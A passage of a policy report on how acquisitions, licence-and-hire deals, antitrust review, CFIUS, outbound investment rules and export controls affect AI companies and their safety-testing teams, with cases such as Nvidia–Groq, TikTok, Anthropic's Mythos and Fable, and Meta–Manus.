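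Meta has hired from another testing firm, Virtue AI, which sells automated red teaming and software that blocks harmful behaviour while an AI system is running. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported in June that founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo were joining Meta along with other members of their team. The companies did not disclose the terms, and it is not publicly known what will happen to the product, the customers' test data or the remaining staff.

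### Better testing inside, less of it outside

In an internal memo seen by Axios, Meta explained the Virtue AI hires by saying that it ships AI products to billions of people and wants specialists who can keep those products safe. This is a serious argument for bringing testers in-house. A tester on staff can examine the unreleased model, talk to the engineers who trained it and check that the repair works, while a startup may find a dangerous fault and then spend weeks persuading a customer to care. A large buyer can also distribute a tool widely. If OpenAI gives every company on its platform a decent red-teaming test by default, many will run one for the first time.

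However, testing has two uses, and a purchase affects them differently. Developers use tests to find faults, which is easier when the tester works closely with them. Governments, customers and the public use tests to decide whether to believe the developer, so they need a tester that is free to publish unwelcome results. Humanloop and Promptfoo mostly helped developers find faults, so their new owners could absorb them with little loss to the public. Scale's leaderboards and its role for the AI Safety Institute were meant to inform outsiders, and a competitor's 49 percent stake makes them harder to rely on even if every promise in the June statement is kept.

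The purchases have probably improved testing inside the buyers and left fewer testers that rival developers would trust. The evidence for the improvement is mostly where people now work, because none of these buyers has published a before-and-after comparison of its own testing. There is somewhat better evidence for the loss of trusted testers, since Scale's customers did pull back. But those reports are about training data rather than testing, and Scale continued to publish rankings and sign agreements with governments.

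Financial auditing faced the same problem. American rules bar an accounting firm from auditing a company that owns a substantial part of it. Since 2002 they have also required a firm to wait a year before auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief came from its own audit team. Under an equivalent rule for AI, Scale could not have graded Meta's models after June 2025, but it could have kept grading other developers' models. Meta might still learn about its rivals through Scale, so testers would also need an ownership rule. The simplest would bar model developers from holding shares in firms that test their competitors' models before release. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR have no shares to sell, but a developer can still hire their staff.

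## Nvidia and Groq: the American antitrust inquiry into hiring deals

On 24 December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion to license the technology of the startup Groq, and hired Groq's chief executive and other leaders. Groq designs chips rather than AI models, and is unrelated to xAI's chatbot Grok. The case is relevant to this report because it may determine whether American competition agencies see licence-and-hire deals before they close. Both companies are American, so the deal crossed no border, and public accounts of it don't mention safety staff or test results.

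### What Nvidia paid for

Groq's chips are for inference, which means running a trained model. Its technology licence to Nvidia is non-exclusive. Groq announced that its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff would join Nvidia to develop the licensed technology. It said it would remain independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and keep running its cloud service, GroqCloud.

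The $20 billion figure came from a Groq investor, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025), which put the startup's earlier valuation at nearly $7 billion. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* gives a total of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and the rest due within a year. The higher figure may include the cost of the hires, but neither company has confirmed this.

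In its annual report, Nvidia valued the technology Groq had already developed at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate. It recorded another $14.4 billion, about 85 percent of the total, as goodwill, which it attributed mainly to "the workforce and future development of the licensed technology". This fits Hutchinson's view that the licence in such deals is largely a way of paying for people, though the goodwill also covers Nvidia's plans for developing the technology.

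Under American accounting rules, a buyer records goodwill when it acquires a business, but not when it acquires separate assets. Nvidia's accounts therefore treat the deal as the acquisition of a business, even though they state that Nvidia bought no shares, existing products or customer contracts. In its accounts for the quarter to April, NVIDIA (2026) listed the unpaid part of the price as "accrued purchase consideration". Accounting definitions don't bind a court in an antitrust case, but Nvidia's treatment of the deal is close to the British regulator's view of Inflection, that a team and its know-how can amount to a business.

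Groq kept its customer contracts, so it is presumably still responsible to GroqCloud's customers if something goes wrong. Nvidia would be responsible for its own products, including one announced in March 2026 that uses Groq's technology.

### Why the deal could close without a filing

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act covers large acquisitions of voting shares, assets, or stakes in bodies such as partnerships (Lindsay, Stilson et al., *HSR Update*, 2026). The companies file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and must then wait, usually for 30 days. Officials with concerns can extend the wait by sending a "second request" for internal documents and data. The Justice Department recently introduced a narrower "targeted" version of this request, which Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* describes as a business-friendly signal.

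Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia's acqui-hire of Groq* reports that Nvidia did not file. The usual legal argument for not filing treats the hiring and the licence separately. It holds that hiring employees is not an acquisition, because nobody can own an employee. A licence can count as an acquired asset, but the agencies have traditionally applied this to exclusive licences, where even the owner gives up the right to use the technology. Groq can still use its technology and license it to others.

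However, a federal regulation requires the agencies to disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to notify, and to judge the deal by its substance. Investigators would have to prove both that purpose and that Nvidia had in substance acquired something the Act covers. An email proposing a licence because it would need no filing might show the purpose, and the goodwill entry could help show the acquisition.

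Nvidia could offer other reasons for choosing a licence. It may have had no use for GroqCloud or its customers, and a company that doesn't buy a startup also avoids most of the startup's liabilities. Speed is another common reason, but it is a weaker defence because part of the time saved is the waiting period.

A company that fails to make a required merger filing can owe a penalty of roughly $53,000 a day. A full year of penalties would come to about $19 million, or 0.1 percent of what Nvidia agreed to pay. That would hardly deter a buyer like Nvidia, which made a profit of $120 billion in its last financial year. A court ruling that such deals require a filing would matter far more, because later buyers would have to wait before hiring the team.

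### The Clayton Act can reach a deal nobody notified

Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, whether or not the companies made a filing. Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reported that FTC commissioner Mark Meador made this point about talent deals in January 2026. The agencies can investigate a deal afterwards and ask a court to undo it.

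Antitrust enforcers would first have to show that the buyer acquired shares or assets. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*, reported a senior FTC staffer's argument that these deals clearly involve acquiring assets. The FTC brings such cases, though, and a court may disagree. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* raises a different obstacle, that antitrust law generally depends on a change of control and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer any. This probably overstates the difficulty, since Section 7 also covers asset purchases and minority stakes that give the buyer no control. The meaning of "assets" looks like the harder problem.

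The agencies would then have to predict what the startup might have become. *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework* (2026), by NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, examines how courts make such predictions. In one Supreme Court case, a coal company's past output exaggerated its importance because most of its reserves were depleted or already committed to customers. A startup's small sales may instead understate what its staff and research could produce. Courts can take this into account. In the case over Illumina's purchase of Grail, an American appeals court accepted a market that included research on cancer tests, although only one company had begun selling such a test.

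Groq is an easier antitrust case than many startups because its product already competed with Nvidia's. In a letter to Nvidia published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), two senators cite a report that OpenAI had been discussing using Groq's chips as an alternative for some tasks until the deal ended the talks. OpenAI later agreed to buy dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. This sequence suggests that the deal steered OpenAI toward Nvidia, but OpenAI may have had other reasons.

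Groq still owns its designs and, according to The Next Web, has been raising $650 million to rebuild. The senators argue that its licence is worth less to anyone else now that the people who would have improved the technology work for Nvidia. How much less depends on facts that outsiders don't have, such as how many engineers left and whether the remaining staff can design another chip.

NAAG suggests looking at a startup's valuation, funding, technical abilities and product plans, and at what both companies wrote about it before the deal. NAAG also shows why late investigations are difficult. Mark Zuckerberg allegedly wrote of Facebook's purchases of young rivals that "what we're really buying is time". The FTC sued under monopoly law years later and lost after the judge found that Facebook's services had come to resemble TikTok and YouTube. By then, nobody could establish what Instagram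 would have done if it had stayed independent.

### From the FTC's warning to the Justice Department's inquiry

American agencies had looked at earlier hiring deals. A February letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists FTC inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, an AI startup that lost its founders and about two-thirds of its staff. It also lists a Justice Department investigation of Google's deal with Character.AI. None of these inquiries is known to have led to a lawsuit.

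FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 16 January 2026 that the agency was beginning to check that hiring deals were not "an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) adds that he ruled out a "one-size-fits-all rule" but thought the FTC might need to issue guidance in the coming months.

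The February letter to Ferguson and the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called the Groq, Scale and Windsurf deals de facto mergers and asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. On 19 March, Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. They asked why Nvidia had not simply bought Groq, what share of the workforce it was hiring, and whether other companies could still license the chip designs. They wanted answers by 3 April.

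Officials criticised hiring deals more sharply that spring. A week after the letter to Huang, the FTC's top antitrust official said such deals appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting, as Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called them a "red flag", according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Antitrust*, which is sceptical of tighter scrutiny.

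On 9 September the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny (summarised in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*, 2026). The department had opened the inquiry soon after the announcement in December and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, describes the questions about Groq as part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began in 2024. The department had announced no outcome by early December 2026.

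The department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal, according to the *New York Times*. Part of the reason may be that the deal would be hard to reverse. Nvidia had closed it and paid $13 billion by 25 January, and on 16 March it announced a processor incorporating Groq's technology. A court could cancel the licence but could not order Ross and his colleagues to return to Groq.

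Nvidia called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Its spokesperson said the system promotes innovation, rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers. The Next Web points out that this defends the result but doesn't explain why Nvidia chose the deal's structure.

The claimed benefits are plausible, though. NAAG accepts that a licence can bring a technology to market faster, that a partnership can give a startup resources it could not get alone, and that innovation can spread when engineers change jobs. Nvidia can also manufacture and sell far more chips than Groq could. But an ordinary purchase could have brought most of these benefits after a review, so they are a better argument for approving the deal than for exempting it from notification.

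Nvidia had already made a similar deal in September 2025, when it licensed technology from the networking startup Enfabrica and hired its chief executive. The Next Web reports that Nvidia later paid $6 billion to license the "model factory" of Poolside, an AI developer, and hired 109 of its staff. The Poolside deal bears more directly on AI safety because Poolside trains models. The outcome of the Groq inquiry could determine whether officials examine the next such deal in advance.

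### Could merger review protect a safety team?

Suppose a large AI developer hires all the safety testers of a smaller rival and licenses their test sets. The rival keeps selling its chatbot with nobody left to check it. This may well be bad for the public, but Section 7 prohibits a deal only if it is likely to harm competition. Without testers, the rival might release new versions sooner and charge less, which could make it a stronger competitor in the short run. The rival could also have dismissed the testers without any deal, and antitrust law would have given officials no reason to object.

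A notification could still help indirectly. The team would normally stay in place during the waiting period, and officials could ask for staff lists, testing budgets, launch reviews and the buyer's plans for the people it was hiring. They could also read messages about why customers had chosen one product over another. The public would see little of this, because the law keeps premerger filings confidential unless they come out in legal proceedings. Officials also could not require the buyer to keep the testers just because testing is valuable, since any such condition would have to address a loss of competition.

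Companies may, however, compete on safety. Antitrust law already treats quality as something rivals compete over, and safety can be part of quality. Law360's *FTC Sues To Block Playground Equipment Deal* reports that in an October 2026 case against the merger of two manufacturers, the FTC alleges lower quality and less innovation as well as higher prices. If a startup wins hospital contracts because its chatbot gives dangerous advice less often, and a competitor then hires the team responsible, hospitals lose a safer option and other suppliers face less pressure. The startup's bids and its customers' emails could prove that it won the contracts on safety.

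This argument is sound but covers a limited range of harms. It applies only when customers can tell which product is safer, which is difficult without trusted outside tests, and care enough to switch. A hospital has good reason to care about bad medical advice, but much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, because nearly all the victims would be other people. Rivals therefore have little commercial incentive to compete on preventing that kind of harm, so an agency would struggle to show that a deal had reduced such competition. Public safety commitments such as those made in Seoul mainly address this same kind of harm.

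Competition can make safety worse, too, if developers shorten their tests to release a model before a rival does. American antitrust law gives this concern little weight. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. That case concerned an agreement between competitors rather than a merger, but a buyer would probably also fail if it argued that the public is safer with fewer AI developers. It could argue that its testers would improve the startup's product, but would need evidence.

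New filing rules are probably not coming soon. A&O Shearman's *The HSR Rollercoaster* estimates that moderate or comprehensive changes would take at least 12 to 18 months, based on how long earlier ones took. In March 2026 the FTC (2026) and the Justice Department asked for comments on the notification form, including whether it should collect more information about foreign investors and compliance with CFIUS reviews. A better form would help with hiring deals only if the parties had to file it.

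## CFIUS and American controls on AI companies, investment and models

Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia are all American, so the main official obstacle to their hiring deals at home was merger control. A foreign buyer of an American AI company also faces review by CFIUS, which can lead the president to reverse the purchase years after it closes. American outbound investment rules limit the money that Americans can put into some Chinese technology companies, and American export controls applied to two of the most advanced AI models for 19 days in 2026.

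### Which deals CFIUS can review

CFIUS is a committee of nine senior officials chaired by the Treasury Secretary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), the committee can review any merger, acquisition or takeover that could put an American business under foreign control. Since 2018 it has also been able to review some minority investments in businesses that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

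CFIUS can review a minority stake in such a business only if the stake comes with certain rights. Latham & Watkins' *CFIUS Booklet Key Questions Answered* (2025) lists these as access to important non-public technical information, a board or observer seat, or involvement in decisions about the sensitive technology or data. For example, a foreign fund that buys 5 percent of a company holding millions of people's health records and receives only financial reports would normally fall outside the rules. If the fund also got an observer seat, CFIUS could review the investment.

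The legal definition of "critical technology" is based largely on existing lists of weapons and export-controlled goods, so an AI model does not qualify merely because it is powerful. The definition matters less when a foreign buyer acquires the whole company, because CFIUS can review a change of control in any industry.

It is less clear whether CFIUS could review a foreign licence-and-hire deal. Its rules exclude purchases of assets that don't amount to a business, so the parties might dispute whether a team is a business, as Microsoft did with the British regulator. CFIUS can also review arrangements designed to evade it. None of the 11 deals presidents have blocked was a licence-and-hire deal, so there is no published decision to go by.

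### From filing to a presidential order

Most filings are voluntary. The main exceptions are deals in which a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in one of the sensitive businesses, and some deals involving technology that needs an export licence. The table lists the steps, which CFIUS describes on its website.

| Step | Time limit | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration (a short form) | 30 days | CFIUS clears the deal, asks for a full notice, starts its own review or reaches no conclusion |
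| Review of a full notice | 45 days | CFIUS clears the deal, with or without conditions, or investigates further |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary cases | CFIUS clears the deal, agrees or imposes conditions, or refers it to the president |
| President's decision | 15 days | The president lets the deal stand, blocks it or orders the buyer to sell |

To block a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security and conclude that other laws are inadequate to deal with the risk.

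Companies file voluntarily because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbor", meaning CFIUS will not reopen it unless, for example, the parties gave false information or broke the conditions of the clearance. If they never file, CFIUS can review the deal at any time, even after the new owner has combined the startup's code with other products and moved its staff to other teams.

In 2025 companies filed 207 full notices with CFIUS. It adopted conditions in 25 of these cases, including some in which the parties gave up the deal. In seven cases the parties abandoned the deal because CFIUS could not find adequate conditions or they refused the ones it proposed. It approved the withdrawal of 61 notices, but the parties refiled 51 of them, often to gain time to negotiate. Presidential orders are rare by comparison, so CFIUS exerts most of its influence in private. The law forbids it to disclose what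 companies file, and it won't confirm that it has received a notice. The public mostly learns about cases when a president issues an order, a company tells its investors or somebody talks to a journalist.

### Conditions on code, data and staff

Conditions usually take the form of a mitigation agreement, a contract in which the companies promise the government to limit the deal's risks. CFIUS's report on 2025 describes agreements that restricted the transfer of trade secrets and technical information, or allowed only authorised people to use certain systems. Others required companies to keep facilities in the United States or to consult the government before moving their data storage. CFIUS also barred certain categories of personnel from some positions, required notice of visits by foreign nationals and limited how the American business could communicate with its foreign investor.

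The report doesn't mention source code, model weights or AI safety, and it doesn't explain whether the personnel categories are based on nationality. But a ban on sharing technical information could easily be written to cover weights. CFIUS could also plausibly require a buyer to keep some safety testers, though there is no public example of it doing so. Closing a team that checks whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon could affect national security in a way that an antitrust agency would have no power to consider.

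The best public example of detailed terms comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app TikTok. In 2017 ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a similar app with many American users, apparently without a CFIUS review, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Orders Chinese Company ByteDance to Divest Its Holdings in TikTok* (2020). CFIUS began asking questions in 2019. On 14 August 2020 President Trump gave ByteDance 90 days to sell whatever supported TikTok's American operations and to give up the data it had obtained from American users. Both companies were registered in the Cayman Islands, according to the order published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Musical.ly by ByteDance Ltd* (2020), but this didn't protect the deal.

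ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case while the parties negotiated. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), a collection of documents from a later lawsuit, includes the draft agreement that TikTok submitted in August 2022. It covered all three subjects:

- Source code: engineers from the American software company Oracle would inspect all of it. They would check every update to the app before release, and changes to the wider platform within 30 days.
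- Data: a separate American subsidiary would hold users' personal information, and ByteDance could see it only under limited procedures. ByteDance could still receive public posts and some other data.
- Staff: the government would approve the subsidiary's key managers. On the board of TikTok's main American company, at least two directors from outside ByteDance would have to be Americans living in the country or citizens of certain allied countries.

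The draft also listed "U.S. trust and safety", which for a video app mainly means moderating content and protecting users, among the ordinary business matters for the main American company's board. At least two of that board's members would be ByteDance employees. The drafters thus treated user safety as a commercial matter unless it affected compliance with the agreement, and gave the stronger protections to code and data.

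The government rejected the draft because some American data would still go to China, ByteDance would keep some control over the American operations, and officials neither trusted the companies to comply nor had the resources to check. An agreement about an AI model would be even harder to police. Inspectors can read source code, but nobody can yet predict everything a model will do from its weights, so inspectors would also need to run tests and would need people who know how to design them.

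The government never enforced the 2020 order. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would effectively ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. A sale would qualify only if it ended all cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each person sees. ByteDance had written the algorithm's original code, and engineers in China were still helping to develop it. The law therefore addressed know-how directly by barring ByteDance's engineers from helping the new owner with the algorithm. A similar rule would probably have prevented Microsoft from lending Inflection's former engineers back to Inflection.

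### Two published orders on closed deals

The next two orders concern suppliers of technology rather than developers of AI models. On 8 July 2025 Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, a Californian maker of video technology that Suirui had owned for more than five years. American government agencies use Jupiter's products, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Issues CFIUS Divestment Order of Chinese-owned Jupiter Systems* (2025).

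The order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited* (Federal Register, 2025), immediately barred Suirui's staff from Jupiter's unpublished source code and technical information. Suirui had 120 days to sell Jupiter, and then had to certify that it had handed over or destroyed its copies. CFIUS could send auditors to check, and could consider the next buyer's citizenship when deciding whether to object to the sale. But once CFIUS had verified them, Suirui could keep assets that Jupiter's subsidiaries in Hong Kong and Shenzhen had acquired or created since the purchase. It may therefore have kept products that its staff developed using what they had learned from Jupiter.

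On 2 January 2026 Trump ordered HieFo to sell a chip business it had bought from Emcore, an American manufacturer, in April 2024. Such chips send data as light through optical fibres, including inside data centres. HieFo was registered in Delaware, but the order was based on a Chinese citizen's control of the company. The price was only $2.9 million, according to Duffy, Slack and colleagues in *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns*. The president can therefore reverse a deal that is too small for merger control.

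The White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* gave HieFo 180 days to sell the assets and required it to report to CFIUS every week. CFIUS could inspect HieFo's records and interview its employees. HieFo also had to destroy or transfer the intellectual property, including copies.

Neither order could remove what people remembered. Semiconductor Today's *US orders HieFo to divest Emcore indium phosphide assets* (2026) describes the original purchase as a management buy-out, so the people who took over the business presumably already knew how to run it. The order took the business away from their company without restricting where they could work next. (Trade secret law and export controls might still limit what they could share.)

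The orders on Musical.ly, Jupiter and Emcore don't mention AI safety practices or model weights. The government was concerned about data, code and chip technology, and none of the three targets mainly developed AI models.

### Rain AI and Cerebras, without a published order

Rain AI, a Californian startup backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, designed chips inspired by the brain. In 2022 Prosperity7, the venture capital arm of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in Rain AI's $25 million funding round. Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023) reported that CFIUS had told Prosperity7 to unwind the deal, and that the fund had sold its shares.

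The claim that CFIUS forced Prosperity7 to sell its stake in Rain AI comes from unnamed people. Prosperity7 did sell the stake to the Silicon Valley firm Grep VC, according to data reported by Firstpost. Both funds, Rain AI and Altman declined to comment, and CFIUS gave only a general statement. The reason for the decision is unknown, and it is only a guess that officials worried about Saudi Arabia's ties with China or about technical information the investor could see. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* that OpenAI later bought some of Rain AI's patents after an attempt to acquire the company failed.

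Cerebras, another Californian AI chip designer, is better documented because it had to disclose its risks to investors as it prepared to go public. G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, supplied more than 80 percent of Cerebras's revenue and had agreed to buy another $335 million of its shares. The two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS. They then changed the purchase to non-voting shares and asked to withdraw the notice, as NBC Miami reported from the prospectus. They argued that buying shares without voting rights no longer needed review.

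CFIUS took months to settle its review of G42's stake in Cerebras. AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) points to G42's earlier ties with the Chinese company Huawei, which G42 had cut before taking a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. On 31 March 2025 Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). It is not publicly known whether the resolution involved any conditions. Cerebras listed its shares in 2026 at a value of about $40 billion.

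Votes are only one way for an investor to gain influence or information, so the argument about voting shares was reasonable but incomplete. Meta's 49 percent stake in Scale AI also had no votes. If a foreign developer had bought that stake and hired Scale's chief executive while he stayed on its board, CFIUS would probably have had grounds to look at his access to technical information. G42's influence over Cerebras may have come more from being its main customer than from its shares. CFIUS reviews investments, not ordinary sales, so export controls would be the more natural way to limit what G42 could buy.

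Public accounts of Rain AI and Cerebras don't mention safety practices or model weights, which is unsurprising for chip companies. The confidential files may contain more.

### American money abroad and the Manus inquiry

Since January 2025 American investors have had to check whether certain investments in Chinese AI, semiconductor and quantum companies are allowed. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Outbound Investment Regulations* explains that the rules apply when a "US person" makes a covered type of investment in a "covered foreign person", meaning a company with the necessary ties to China and to one of the listed technologies. The rules ban some investments and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. Unlike CFIUS, the Treasury does not normally clear deals beforehand, so investors and their lawyers have to apply the rules themselves.

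The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, a startup with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks such as research or building a website. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported in May, citing two unnamed people, that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the new rules covered the investment. Benchmark had not notified the Treasury because its lawyers thought it didn't have to.

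One of the lawyers' two arguments was that Manus was a "wrapper", a company that builds a product on other companies' models. It used models from Anthropic, Alibaba and others, and only fine-tuned some of them, meaning it gave them a limited amount of extra training. This argument has some force because the rules concern companies that develop AI systems, and they partly measure those systems by the computing power used in training, which may be very little for a wrapper. But Manus's chief scientist had written that its agent showed "emergent capabilities", and Semafor observed that much recent progress had come from better ways of running existing models. A rule based on training could therefore miss a company that makes AI considerably more capable.

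The other argument was that Manus was not really a Chinese company. Its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands, its employees worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and it stored its data outside China. This argument seems weaker, since the rules also consider where a company has its headquarters and does most of its business. China later treated Manus as subject to its authority when it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the startup.

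The outcome of the Treasury inquiry is not public. Reports about it did not mention how Manus tested its agent or prevented misuse, although an agent that acts on its own raises obvious safety issues. The rules would have treated the investment the same way whether or not Benchmark's partners pressed Manus to do more testing.

Congress has since put the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 (COINS Act). In April 2026 the existing Treasury rules still applied for the time being, according to Freshfields' *New outbound investment legislation and FAQs* (2026), which says the new law largely codifies the programme, with some changes. The administration ordered a review of the programme in early 2025, but the Senate Banking Committee's *Outbound Investment Letter* complained that the review was more than six months late.

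### When an explanation counts as an export

American export controls also apply inside the country. If a company shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign employee in California, even in conversation, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule generally doesn't apply to permanent residents.

US export controls made little difference to most AI safety work. They do not cover published research, and a French tester at an American AI company ordinarily needed no licence to attack its chatbot and write up the results. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

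On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further with a single company, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence for any export or transfer of its new Mythos and Fable models, including access by foreigners anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). To keep them publicly available without a licence, it would have had to check every user's nationality.

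The department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company without changing the published rules. Just Security notes that officials had fairly often sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters are not normally public, and one this broad was unprecedented.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a copy seen by Reuters and reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A worldwide ban was a blunt response to that risk because it also cut off British hospitals and Anthropic's Canadian engineers. The best argument for the ban is that a hostile agency could easily get an account through someone in a friendly country, though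 the agency could also use an American front, which a nationality test would not have stopped.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Export law governs transfers of technology, but a chatbot's users receive answers, not a copy of the model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the law lets officials control the use of a model. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

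Late in June the government allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos. It then lifted the export controls, and Fable became available worldwide again on 1 July. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks. The government had imposed the controls partly because people might misuse a model, and it lifted them after Anthropic promised to manage that risk, so safety practices affected the outcome, unlike in any of the published CFIUS orders.

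### A foreign owner without access to the model

Export controls can still restrict an AI company's models after CFIUS clears its sale. Suppose a Japanese company buys an American AI developer and CFIUS approves the deal. If the Commerce Department then sends the developer a letter like Anthropic's, the Japanese parent still owns the company and receives its profits, but its engineers in Tokyo can't use the main model or receive a copy of the weights. The parent could also be unable to check the model's safety itself. It would then have to rely on the subsidiary's reports, and perhaps on a summary that leaves out controlled details.

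The subsidiary's own safety work could suffer too. The June letter made no exception for safety staff, so a foreign tester at Anthropic needed a licence just as a foreign customer did. Testers working for a foreign government would also need one. If the tester who best understood a dangerous fault were Indian or German, the company could lose access to that knowledge while still employing the tester.

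A foreign startup that sells to an American buyer faces a similar risk. Many of the Google DeepMind staff in London who help build Gemini are not American. A letter covering Gemini could stop them from working on it until Google obtained licences, even though Google has owned their laboratory since 2014. Know-how that such a team sends to the United States may also need an American licence to come back, if officials have since restricted its export. China's 2026 rules on sending engineers abroad address the same problem for know-how leaving China.

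Buyers can prepare for some of this by having qualified testers in each country, agreeing in advance who will pay if a licence is late, and keeping evaluation results that contain no controlled information separate. But a contract between a buyer and a startup can't guarantee access if a government decides to withdraw it. Anthropic had to withdraw its models within hours of receiving the letter, and a buyer moving a safety team might get as little warning.

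## Meta and Manus: how China ordered a completed sale undone

On 27 April 2026 China's NDRC ordered Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent startup backed by Benchmark, to be reversed on national security grounds. The sale had closed in December 2025, and O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) describes the order as the first to undo a completed deal under China's current review rules. Meta is American, and Manus had its headquarters and operating company in Singapore, so on paper neither side was Chinese.

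### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

The most detailed public chronology is by a Chinese disputes lawyer writing for the legal publisher Chambers. Xiao Hong, Manus's founder, started his first software company in Wuhan in about 2015. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology was set up in April 2022, and its engineers reportedly developed the early version of Manus. Xiao still held 28 percent of the company in early 2025. A Singaporean company, Butterfly Effect Pte, was set up in 2023, and Google's app store lists it as the developer of Manus. Manus opened to invited users around 6 March 2025. That spring Benchmark led the $75 million funding round, and one of its partners joined the board.

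Lawyers at the Chinese firm JT&N describe the structure differently in CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction* (2026). They write that another Beijing company, Red Butterfly Technology, launched the agent, and that the company's founder and investors owned it through companies in the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong. Both accounts place the early development in China.

In June and July 2025 Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. According to Asia Times, it cut its mainland China team from more than 120 people to about 40 core members, whom it relocated. It also cleared its Chinese social media accounts and blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million.

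American investment rules encourage this kind of move. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) explains that American funds, under pressure to avoid exposure to China, often require startups with Chinese origins to relocate key staff, close their Chinese operations and stop serving Chinese users. Manus did all three, though whether Benchmark asked it to is not publicly known. These steps can persuade American officials that a startup has left China, but Chinese officials may see them as a planned removal of Chinese technology.

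On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta and would continue to operate from Singapore. The companies never disclosed the price, but press estimates range from $2 billion to $3 billion. According to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), Meta promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus" and that Manus would end its services and operations in China.

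### The inquiry and the travel bar

China's first official response came on 8 January 2026. MOFCOM's spokesperson, He Yadong, said the ministry would work with other departments to assess whether the purchase complied with the rules on export control, technology import and export, and overseas investment (Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026)). He did not mention a security review, but unnamed people told reporters the same day that officials were already considering national security (Bloomberg Law's *China Reviews Meta’s $2 Billion Deal to Buy AI Startup Manus* (2026)).

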